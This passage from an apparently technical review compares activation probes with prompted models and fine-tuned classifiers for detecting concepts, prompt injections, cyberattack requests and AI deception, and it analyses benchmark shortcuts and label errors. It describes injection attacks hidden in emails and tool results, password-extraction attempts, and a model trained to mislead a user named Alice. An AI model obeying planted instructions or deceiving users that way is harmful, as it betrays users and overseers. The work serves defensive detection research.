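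Raw F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable, partly because F1 depends on how common the concepts are. In the earlier version of the paper, the group reported that a detector that always answers yes would have an F1 of 0.34 on OpenSurfaces and 0.10 on GoEmotions. Llama scores 0.57 on OpenSurfaces and 0.45 on GoEmotions, so its gain over that detector is larger on GoEmotions (0.35, compared with 0.23) even though its F1 is lower. Even after this correction, the datasets differ in difficulty and label quality, so the table can't show whether images are easier than texts. Its highest scores are for everyday objects in photographs, but Llama, the only model tested on both images and texts, scores higher on the topics of software reviews than on materials in photographs.

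### Audio

Nalagatla and colleagues tested their sign-based method on an audio model, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, using ESC-50, a set of short recordings in 50 classes of environmental sound. The AUROC was above 0.70 for all 50 classes and above 0.80 for 47 of them. On the audio model and the two image models, replacing a linear classifier with a larger, non-linear one raised AUROC by at most 0.007, which suggests that linear detectors work almost as well as non-linear ones in these modalities too.

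This test is easier than most of the image and text tests above. Each recording has a single label, so the detector doesn't have to find a dog's bark among traffic and voices, or determine when it occurs. The audio model had also learned from labelled sounds, and the difference between DINOv2 and ViT-Base shows how much that can help. The results make it plausible that concept detection works for sound, but they don't show which aggregation rule would be best for a long recording where the concept lasts only a second.

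## How should a detector be compared with prompting?

Someone who wants to know whether a text is sarcastic can ask a language model. This takes no labelled examples and no access to activations, and switching to another concept only requires rewriting one sentence. A detector built on activations is worth the extra effort only if it is more accurate or uses less compute. When the test data resembles the training data, a probe is usually more accurate than prompting the model it was trained on. On unfamiliar data, a strong prompted model often does as well or better, and the probe's main advantage is that it needs very little compute.

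### Three rivals

Researchers can prompt the same model whose activations the detector reads. This tests whether the activations hold usable information that the model's answer leaves out. If the detector is more accurate, that is evidence that they do, but the result may not matter to someone choosing a filter, who could prompt a better model.

Comparing the detector with a different prompted model, often a larger one, shows whether the detector is worth using in practice. It doesn't show what the probed model represents, because the two models may have learned different things.

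The third method to compare with the probe is a fine-tuned classifier, a language model whose weights researchers have adjusted using labelled examples. If both are trained on the same labels, the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving the network's weights fixed.

### The model's answer is also a concept score

Suppose a researcher adds the question "Is this text sarcastic?" after a text. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the last token's final activation $z$. In most language models, the log odds of "Yes" against "No" are

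$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = z\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})$$

where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score those two tokens. This has the same form as any concept score, with $u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}}$ as the concept vector. A linear probe on the same activation could copy that vector, and with enough labels it can find a better one, perhaps at an earlier layer.

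It would therefore be surprising if a well-trained probe did worse than the model's answer on familiar data. But labels can help a probe in ways that have little to do with hidden knowledge. Researchers use them to set the probe's threshold, and the probe learns from them which borderline cases the annotators counted as examples of a vague concept. In a fair comparison, the prompted model gets similar help. Researchers can choose its threshold and wording on the same validation data and put some of the labelled examples into the prompt.

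### Graded answers and thresholds

A bare yes or no comes with a threshold that nobody chose, and F1 can punish this severely. Suppose a detector outputs yes for $Y$ examples and is right about $T$ of them, and $C$ examples contain the concept. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{C+Y}$$

If the detector outputs yes for one more example, which contains the concept with probability $p$, the expected numerator of F1 grows by $2p$ and the denominator by 1. F1 should therefore rise whenever $p$ is greater than half the current F1. For example, a detector with an F1 of 0.5 should output yes for any example with a probability above 0.25. A model that answers yes only when it assigns the concept a probability above 0.5 gives sensible answers, but its F1 is lower than it would be with a lower threshold.

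In the SuperActivator study, Goldberg and colleagues tuned the threshold of every other detector for F1, but a prompted yes-or-no answer has no threshold to tune. On the school essays, prompting Llama gave an F1 of 0.29, while the score of a random token gave 0.42. A random token is unlikely to be a better guide to whether an essay contains a rebuttal. More likely, the tuned threshold let the random-token detector output yes for most essays, which gives a moderate F1 when the concept is common, while Llama answered no too often. On the other five datasets, the maximum token score beat prompting by 0.08 to 0.20. It is unclear how much of that lead would remain if prompting had a tuned threshold on the probability of "Yes".

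AxBench comes closer to a fair test. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate the presence of each concept from 0 to 2 and measured AUROC, which needs no threshold. Prompting averaged 0.929 and difference in means averaged 0.942. Prompting scored 0.910, 0.921, 0.940 and 0.943 on the four sets of concepts. Because it doesn't use a layer, these scores differ only because the concepts and texts differ. On the last set, prompting scored higher than every method that used activations.

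A scale with three levels also produces many ties, which lower the AUROC. If a continuous score is normally distributed in both groups, with the same spread and an AUROC of 0.948, rounding it to three levels lowers the AUROC to about 0.92 at best. That loss is more than twice the gap between prompting and difference in means, so a finer scale might have put prompting first.

### How much the wording matters

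In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will process, such as an email. The test used 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some with injections hidden in outside material. The prompted detector was Llama-3.1-8B, given the same task in four wordings. The probe read activations from the same model and had not been trained on the dataset it was tested on.

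The last column of the table gives an estimate of the separation $d$ between the two groups, in standard deviations, calculated from the two measured rates. The estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

| Detector | Injections detected | False positive rate | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without examples | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.97 |
| Question that names the attack | 23.5% | 0.5% | 1.85 |
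| Three examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.71 |
| Model told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 2.36 |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.4% | 2.30 |

Detection rates alone don't show how well a prompt separates the groups. Adding three examples gave twice the detection rate of naming the attack, but it produced far more false alarms and, by the estimate in the last column, separated the groups slightly less well. The security-analyst wording seems to have separated them about as well as the probe, with a much more lenient threshold.

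At that threshold the security-analyst prompt is useless as a filter. If 1,000 prompts in a million were attacks, it would catch 930 of them and raise about 189,000 false alarms. It flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A prompted judge's threshold can be moved, as a probe's can, if the model's probabilities are available. Llama-3.1-8B is an open model, and Hazenoot and colleagues used its probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. Fomin's argument that such a judge has only one fixed operating point therefore holds only for written verdicts. With a stricter threshold, the security-analyst prompt might have matched the probe. The normal approximation is too rough to settle this, especially since the false alarms are concentrated in particular kinds of harmless text.

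The probe's apparent advantage also depends on how the prompt is worded. In the paper's main comparison, which uses the question without examples, the probe detects 66.7% of injections in outside material and the judge detects 7.1%. With three examples in the prompt and nearly equal false positive rates, the gap is 22 percentage points. Fomin also asked the model to reason first, but it reached its output limit before giving a verdict. A longer limit might have fixed that.

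Stronger models may be less sensitive to prompt wording. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their prompt for detecting cyberattack requests with Gemini models and saw no significant improvement. Wording can also affect probes if researchers embed each text in a prompt before taking activations. On the governance sentences, seven such prompts changed a last-token probe's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and that of concept vectors by 7 to 9. Prompts that defined governance did better than the bare sentence and a short question, which did worst.

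### Signals that the answer misses

The case that models hold information their answers don't reveal looks strongest in computer security. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. On 152 functions from projects left out of training, covering the same four types of flaw as the training data, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77 across five models. The models' own yes-or-no answers reached 0.49 to 0.52.

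A model's answers can contain information even when their accuracy is near 0.5. A flawed function and its fix may differ by one line. If the model gives both the same verdict, exactly one verdict is correct, even if the model assigns a slightly higher probability of a flaw to the flawed version. In a second test, on real vulnerabilities, the written verdicts were identical for 72% to 97% of pairs.

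For that test, Wiryadi therefore compared graded scores. The test used 147 disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, each fixed by changing one function. The table shows how often each method scored the flawed version higher than the fixed one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
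|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Prompt with a few examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning first | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

The probe leads for every model, but by much less than on familiar flaws. Its lead over the prompt that asks for reasoning first ranges from 3 to 16 points and is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. The five models were also tested on the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

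DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is far below chance. Asked without examples, the model usually rated the fixed version as more suspicious than the flawed one, so its answers did carry a signal. Perhaps fixes add checks that draw attention to a danger. If few of the pairs were ties, reversing the model's answers would give about 66%, which is higher than the probe's 60.8%. A handful of labelled pairs would be enough to show that the score should be reversed, but the comparison gave prompting no way to make that correction.

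Hazenoot and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this comparison on their sentences about environmental, social and governance topics. They used the probability of "yes" as the score for each of four models and compared it with probes trained on 1,000 sentences, testing both on the same 500 sentences. The probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC. The AUROC difference was statistically significant in eight combinations after correction for multiple tests. They also tried concept vectors extracted from a non-linear classifier, and the best of these had a higher AUROC than the model's answer in only eight of the 12 combinations.

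AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is placed, so the labels must have improved the ranking to produce the gap. They helped least on environmental sentences, where the models' answers already had AUROCs of 0.969 to 0.980. On governance, the answers scored 0.830 to 0.861, and probes tested by cross-validation on the full dataset scored about 0.91. It is not obvious what counts as governance, so some of the gap may come from the probes learning the annotators' rules, which the prompt's definition could only summarise. The answers were also at a small disadvantage because the researchers had chosen the wordings that worked best for the concept vectors.

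Unlike prompting, a probe needs labelled data. With 100 labelled sentences, the probe matched the accuracy of the model's answer in eight of the 12 combinations, and with 250 it did so in 11. Someone with only a few dozen labels may do just as well by prompting the model.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

The probes can be compared with classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same sentences. The best of these classifiers reached accuracies of 0.957, 0.934 and 0.897 on the three topics. The best probes were 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points lower, so leaving the network fixed lowered accuracy only slightly, except on governance.

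The probe is probably not a cost-effective alternative to fine-tuning for this use, although Hazenoot and colleagues call it one. It requires a model with at least 8 billion parameters to process every sentence inside a special prompt. DistilRoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned classifiers, has about 82 million parameters and needs roughly a hundredth of the compute to run. The probe makes more economic sense when a large model is processing the text anyway.

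Comparing a probe with a ready-made classifier helps a buyer choose a product, but it gives little evidence about whether fine-tuning is better than probing, because the classifier was trained on different data and labels, often for another task. Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect harmful conversations, detected 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests in Fomin's data, while the probe detected 69.7% and raised more false alarms. For injections in outside material, Llama Guard detected 27.4% and the probe 66.7%. Of two classifiers sold or shared as injection detectors, one detected only 8% of these injections, and the other detected nearly all of them but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

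### Prompting on unfamiliar data

Prompting does better when the data is unlike the probe's training examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. The probes were trained on examples written by GPT-4o and tested on data from six other collections, including medical notes and real requests to chatbots.

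The researchers tested the prompted models under fairer conditions than most studies do. They gave each model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and used the continuations' relative probability as a graded score. They also tried several prompt templates for each model.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, higher than prompted Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B both did better than the probes, which used Llama-3.3-70B's activations. The gap was clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best prompted model found 55%. GPT-4o supplied both the training data and the test labels. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels, but detectors still score higher on this benchmark when they agree with GPT-4o about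 what is high-stakes.

The researchers then gave the probes some labelled examples from the test collections. As few as 32 improved the probes' performance, and with more the probes outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This fits the view that much of a probe's advantage comes from labels that match the test data. However, the comparison is uneven, because the fine-tuned baselines were not trained on those examples and the prompts did not include them. Tillman and Mossing found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting without this extra step. The high-stakes paper suggests that Tillman and Mossing's results differed because their training data was closer to their test data and their prompts were less carefully tuned.

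Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result with cyberattack probes. They compared probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations with prompted versions of Flash, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash Lite. The table shows error rates for prompted Flash, prompted Pro and the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Error | Flash, prompted | Pro, prompted | Selected probe |
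|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Missed attacks hidden in stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |
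| Weighted error over all nine test sets | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% |

The paper's results don't support its claim that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. The best probe without special training on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.50%, which was higher than Flash's and Pro's but lower than Flash Lite's 3.71%. The uncertainty is large enough that the probe, Flash and Pro could be equally good.

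The ranking also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Here, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. In a simple average of the nine error rates, that probe would have the lowest error, 9.4%, followed by Flash with 10.3%. The weighting is reasonable for a filter on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, but a company with other priorities could choose different weights and get a different ranking.

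The comparison favoured the probes. For each kind of probe, the researchers kept the training run with the lowest validation error out of 100 and set its threshold to minimise the weighted error. The prompted models gave a plain verdict with no threshold to adjust. Flash still did slightly better than the probes, which suggests that its answer leaves out little of what these probes could find.

### What a probe saves

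A language model with $N$ parameters performs roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, so a second model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion. A linear probe on the 8,192 numbers of a Llama-3.3-70B activation needs about 16,000, a millionth as many, which is the basis for the high-stakes paper's claim that probes reduce compute by six orders of magnitude. The Gemini probes contain small neural networks but still use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to prompt a Gemini model.

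These figures assume that the monitored model has already processed the text. They leave out the cost of labelling and training, which can be high for long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive.

No useful language model uses as little compute as a probe, so comparing the two at equal compute is nearly impossible. It is more practical to ask how to divide a fixed amount of compute between them.

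### Using both

In a cascade, the probe scores every input and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. The Gemini version uses two thresholds. It clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Prompted Gemini classifies the prompts in between.

A cascade can be more accurate than either part if the two make different mistakes. For example, a probe might classify 920 of 1,000 prompts with high confidence and get 10 of them wrong, while the language model would get 14 of the same 920 wrong. On the remaining 80, the probe would make 30 mistakes and the language model 8. The probe alone would make 40 mistakes and the language model alone 22. The cascade would make 18, because it uses the probe for the 920 prompts and the language model for the other 80.

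Kramár and colleagues measured a lower error when they sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash than when they used either Flash or the probe alone. They also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, since sending 8% of prompts of average length to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as using it for everything. The improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers drew the curve by plotting test errors for many thresholds, so its lowest point looks a little better than it would on new traffic. Combining the probe with Flash worked better than combining it with Pro at every cost.

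The high-stakes study instead ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as using that model for all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters also improved the results, even though that model was worse than the probe on its own. No cascade beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but some came close with much less computation.

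The median rule suits those test sets because half of their conversations were high-stakes, so the hardest cases lay near the middle of the ranking. On real traffic, where perhaps one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the median conversation would be obviously harmless. The rule would waste most of the budget on easy cases, so thresholds placed around the probe's decision boundary would work better.

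The two parts of the cascade also have to make different mistakes. The high-stakes probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". A language model that considers the whole question could correct this kind of mistake, but the cascade doesn't send it the text if the probe is confidently wrong.

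### Older and newer models

Most of the prompted models in these comparisons are no longer current. The Llama models date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025. The newest is Gemma-4-31B, a medium-sized open model from 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so prompting probably works better now than these results suggest, at least when the probe can be compared with any prompted model. When the probe and the prompt must use the same model, a better model may improve both, and it is harder to predict which will improve more.

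Better models won't necessarily close every gap. On the governance sentences, Gemma-4-31B's answers had an AUROC of 0.834, no better than the 0.842 of Llama-3.1-8B, a model a quarter of its size. If the problem is that the models don't know what the annotators meant by governance, the prompt needs a fuller definition or a few labelled examples. Hazenoot and colleagues tested definitions but not examples.

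## Do benchmark scores survive on new data?

Detectors usually score lower on a new dataset than on unused examples from their training datasets, but the size of the drop varies widely. Fomin tested detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Accuracy hardly changed on some datasets, but on another, the detector for a different model missed every attack.

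### How a detector can score well without the concept

Almost any feature that is more common among the positives than the negatives can serve as a shortcut. If it occurs in a share $a$ of the positives and a share $b$ of the negatives, a detector that responds to nothing else has

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

Suppose 80% of the sarcastic texts in a test set are about politics, but only 20% of the sincere ones are. A probe that detects only politics would then reach 80% accuracy without recognising any sarcasm.

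Differences in text length can also inflate AUROC. The maximum token score tends to rise with the number of tokens, so if the positives are longer, even a random concept vector can give an AUROC above 0.5. Writing style can predict the label too when one language model writes the positives and people or another model write the negatives.

The format of Mosscap, one of Fomin's datasets, allows a shortcut. The dataset consists of about 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Each attempt comes after the same system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a user's message), which contains the password. The dataset has no harmless messages, so a detector can get every example right by recognising the system prompt.

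Testing on held-out examples from the same source can't reveal a shortcut, because $a$ and $b$ have the same values there as in the training data. On data from another source, $a$ and $b$ may be equal, in which case the politics detector scores 0.5, or their order may be reversed, in which case it scores below 0.5.

### Word counts on AxBench

Wu and colleagues included a bag-of-words baseline in AxBench, which fits a logistic regression to the number of times each word occurs in a text. Its average AUROC is 0.914, close to the 0.942 of the best method, difference in means. Its scores on the four sets of concepts range from 0.904 to 0.931.

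Wu and colleagues say that the baseline exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Their procedure suggests two sources of such biases. GPT-4o mini had to work the concept into each positive, and the easiest way to do that is to name it. A detector can also use the genre of the text. A language model first assigned each concept to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the positives answer instructions from that genre. The ordinary negatives answer instructions from all three genres, and 15% of those instructions are about code. For a code concept, a detector that recognises only code would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.925 against these negatives.

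The baseline shows that vocabulary is enough to solve most of this benchmark, so a score of 0.94 is weak evidence that a model's activations hold anything about a concept beyond the words that go with it. The activation detectors may not depend on the same words as the baseline, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. Relying on words is also fine for some concepts. A detector for the Golden Gate Bridge that looks for those words is a good one and will probably work on new text. A detector for something more abstract, such as regret, is more likely to fail on new text if it relies only on the phrases GPT-4o mini uses to express it.

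The small gap in the average may also hide a larger one on hard negatives. Suppose half of the negatives in a test set are ordinary and both methods separate these perfectly from the positives. The overall scores of 0.914 and 0.942 would then imply 0.828 and 0.884 against the hard negatives, a gap twice as wide. Separate scores for the two kinds of negative would show whether this is the case.

### Ways to build a test set

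Every way of building a test set invites some artefact, but most artefacts have a fairly cheap check.

| Test set | Likely artefact | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Natural texts with human labels | The source or topic predicts the label | Try to predict the label from source, length and word counts |
| Positives written by a language model | The model's style, or its habit of naming the concept | Have the same model write the negatives, and test on human writing |
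| Hard negatives | They cover only the confusions their designer thought of | Score them separately, and add new ones based on real false alarms |
| Matched rewrites of one passage | Traces of editing, and labels that depend on a few words | Rewrite both versions, and keep each pair in the same fold |
| Labelled text in generated context | The context differs between positives and negatives | Remove the labelled text and score the context alone |

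**Natural texts.** Ten of the 17 concepts in *PoolBench* use unedited passages for most of their data. For academic tone, Agarwal took the positives from abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives from Reddit. Bureaucratic style uses summaries of US bills as positives and Yelp reviews as negatives, and narrative uses short fiction and Wikipedia. Using separate sources lets a probe detect the source instead of the concept, because the source predicts the label perfectly. *PoolBench* claims that separate sources prevent this.

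For five of the six highest-scoring concepts, the positive and negative examples come from different collections. For the sixth, planning, they come from the same collections, but the negatives exclude passages with planning keywords, so a detector of those keywords would produce no false positives. For film reviews, where both positives and negatives come from one collection, the average AUROC is between 0.70 and 0.90. Academic tone may be easier to detect than a reviewer's opinion, but this comparison can't establish that because the datasets were also built differently.

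Topics can cause the same problem within a single dataset. The school essays that Goldberg and colleagues used answer 15 writing prompts. If some prompts draw more rebuttals than others, a detector could learn to recognize topics instead of rebuttals. Training without any essays on a few prompts, then testing on those essays, would reveal this.

The hard negatives in AxBench appear only in the test set, so no method can learn from the training texts how to reject them. But they mostly test whether a method confuses different senses of a word. A dog detector could reject them all and still respond to "we have never owned a dog" or to an article about wolves.

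**Matched rewrites.** For the other seven concepts in *PoolBench*, a set of rules removes or replaces the words that signal the concept, such as "because" for causation. The original and the rewrite share a topic and differ by at most 25 tokens, which rules out several shortcuts. However, the rules can leave awkward sentences, and the labels depend more on the signal words than on the meaning. For example, "The road was icy. The car skidded" would count as a negative because it has no causal connective, even though readers would infer that the ice caused the skid.

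Researchers also have to keep pairs together when they split the data. Separating them is a likely reason five of these concepts scored well below 0.5. Agarwal's audit for duplicates found 87 texts in both the training and test data, but it looked only for exact copies, so it would have missed a rewritten version of the same passage.

Two of Goldberg and colleagues' datasets, including GoEmotions, surround short human texts with sentences from GPT-4o. For each Reddit comment in GoEmotions, GPT-4o wrote five neutral contexts and then chose the best. According to the description of the procedure, GPT-4o did this for every comment, whatever its emotion. Its style is therefore present in all the texts, and a probe can't use it to predict much about the label.

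In iSarcasm, only the sarcastic texts preserve a person's exact words. GPT-4o could reword the sincere ones when it expanded them, so a detector could separate the two based on whether a person wrote part of the text. This would explain why even a random token did well. Keeping the original wording of the sincere versions and adding the same kind of context would remove the difference.

### Wrong and disputed labels

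Random labelling errors lower scores and shrink the differences between detectors. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a detector with a true accuracy of 0.95 will score 0.86, and one with a true accuracy of 0.90 will score 0.82.

Small labelling error rates distort scores much more when the concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the others as positive, the labels include 99 false positives alongside the 100 true positives. A perfect detector would find only about half of the labelled positives, for an F1 of 0.67.

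Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones because they can give a less accurate detector the higher score. If annotators mark every sentence containing the word "green" as environmental, a keyword detector will outscore one that correctly identifies environmental sentences. The usual remedy is to have experts recheck a sample of the labels. The sample should include labels the detector agrees with as well as those it disagrees with, because correcting only the disagreements can raise its score but never lower it.

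For some concepts, better annotators wouldn't be enough to produce reliable labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as an AI system systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve something. Whether a text counts depends on what the system believes and wants, which annotators can't see in the text.

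One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This misleads Alice, but the model probably has no plan for what she should believe. Smith and colleagues propose testing for strategy by changing what the other party knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as a bluffing poker player's would if the opponent had already seen the cards.

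Role-play is another difficulty. MASK, an honesty benchmark, has a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that all documents were safe. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing fiction isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer models mostly called them implausible. Smith and colleagues admit that the wording of the question may have influenced their answers.

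A prompt may also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. In the MASK scenarios, the same request almost always made it drop the character. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably accepted the new identity, which would make its claim a mistake rather than a lie. Gemini could also have been obeying the system prompt, but they think this is less likely because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

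Wrong labels can change which detector scores best. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers labelled deceptive in a test set are really role-play. A detector that responds only to real deception would have a recall of at most 40%, while one that responds only to role-play could reach 60%.

Detectors could target any statement that a model believes to be false, rather than only strategic deception. Such statements are much easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing the model's beliefs. Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning, where a stated plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But then every positive example contains words about deceiving, and a detector that only responds to those words will get a perfect score. If the model deceives without writing down a plan, the example is labelled "honest", so the test can't show whether the detector would catch that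 kind of deception.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's study uses 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information such as passwords. The detector is a logistic regression on the activation of the last token of the user's message.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test data. In the stricter test, leave-one-dataset-out, the probe trains on all datasets but one and classifies the prompts in the one left out. Fomin merged a small dataset into a related one, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn and calculated one AUROC from all the predictions.

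| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out-dataset AUROC | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9 according to the paper's own AUROCs, but the difference is unimportant. The four models looked equally good under cross-validation but differed clearly on the stricter test. Fomin chose the layers for this comparison by their accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the held-out scores are probably a little too high.

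Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison dataset by dataset. The table shows accuracy for Llama.

| Dataset | Official test set, same source as training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Deepset's official test set has only 116 texts, so its 2.5-point drop could easily be chance.

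Part of the drop in AUROC may come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be calculated for them individually. The overall AUROC compares malicious prompts in one dataset with harmless prompts in others, and a different probe scored each dataset. If one probe's scores all run low, the overall AUROC falls even when that probe would rank prompts well within a dataset. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking also suffered. Among the six datasets with both kinds of prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

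The most extreme result was on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 conversations in which a tool returns a malicious instruction to an AI agent. With this dataset held out, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, it detected 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another.

All the InjecAgent conversations have the same structure, so their scores probably lie close together, and a modest shift can move nearly all of them across the threshold. The result is then closer to one observation than to 1,054. The collection also seems to have no harmless conversations with this structure. A probe that flagged every tool call would detect 100% of the attacks, so even the 98.9% may not reflect any ability to recognise an injection.

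On Llama, more flexible probes did worse than the linear probe on held-out data. A small neural network on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.841 and a probe on SAE features reached 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. On Gemma-3-27B, however, the SAE probe was more accurate than the ordinary probe (76.2% vs. 68.3%), so the ranking of methods on new data can depend on the model.

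### What the probes may have learned instead

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89.1% with ordinary activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

A probe could have scored well here just by recognising each prompt's source. Based on the datasets' sizes and labels, always choosing the more common label in a prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97, close to the probes' 0.996. But the probes must have learned more than the source, since they reached 94.5% on new examples from Jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are malicious and knowing the source doesn't help predict the label.

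Fomin also looked for the individual SAE features responsible. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.1 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.05, which suggests it matters mainly because of that one dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for each model, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

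Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. They would have looked like plausible attack features to anyone who checked only how often they were active.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. When two features carry similar information, a probe can shift weight from one to the other after a small change in the data. Taking the minimum over many datasets also makes a low value more likely. When Fomin removed all 14 features, average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.001, so other features apparently carry the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that these 14 features cause the gap.

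None of seven standard remedies did much for results on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
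| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin takes this as a sign that information about which dataset a prompt came from overlaps with information about whether it is malicious. Some overlap is unavoidable in this collection because most of the datasets have only one label, so whatever separates malicious prompts from harmless ones also helps identify the dataset.

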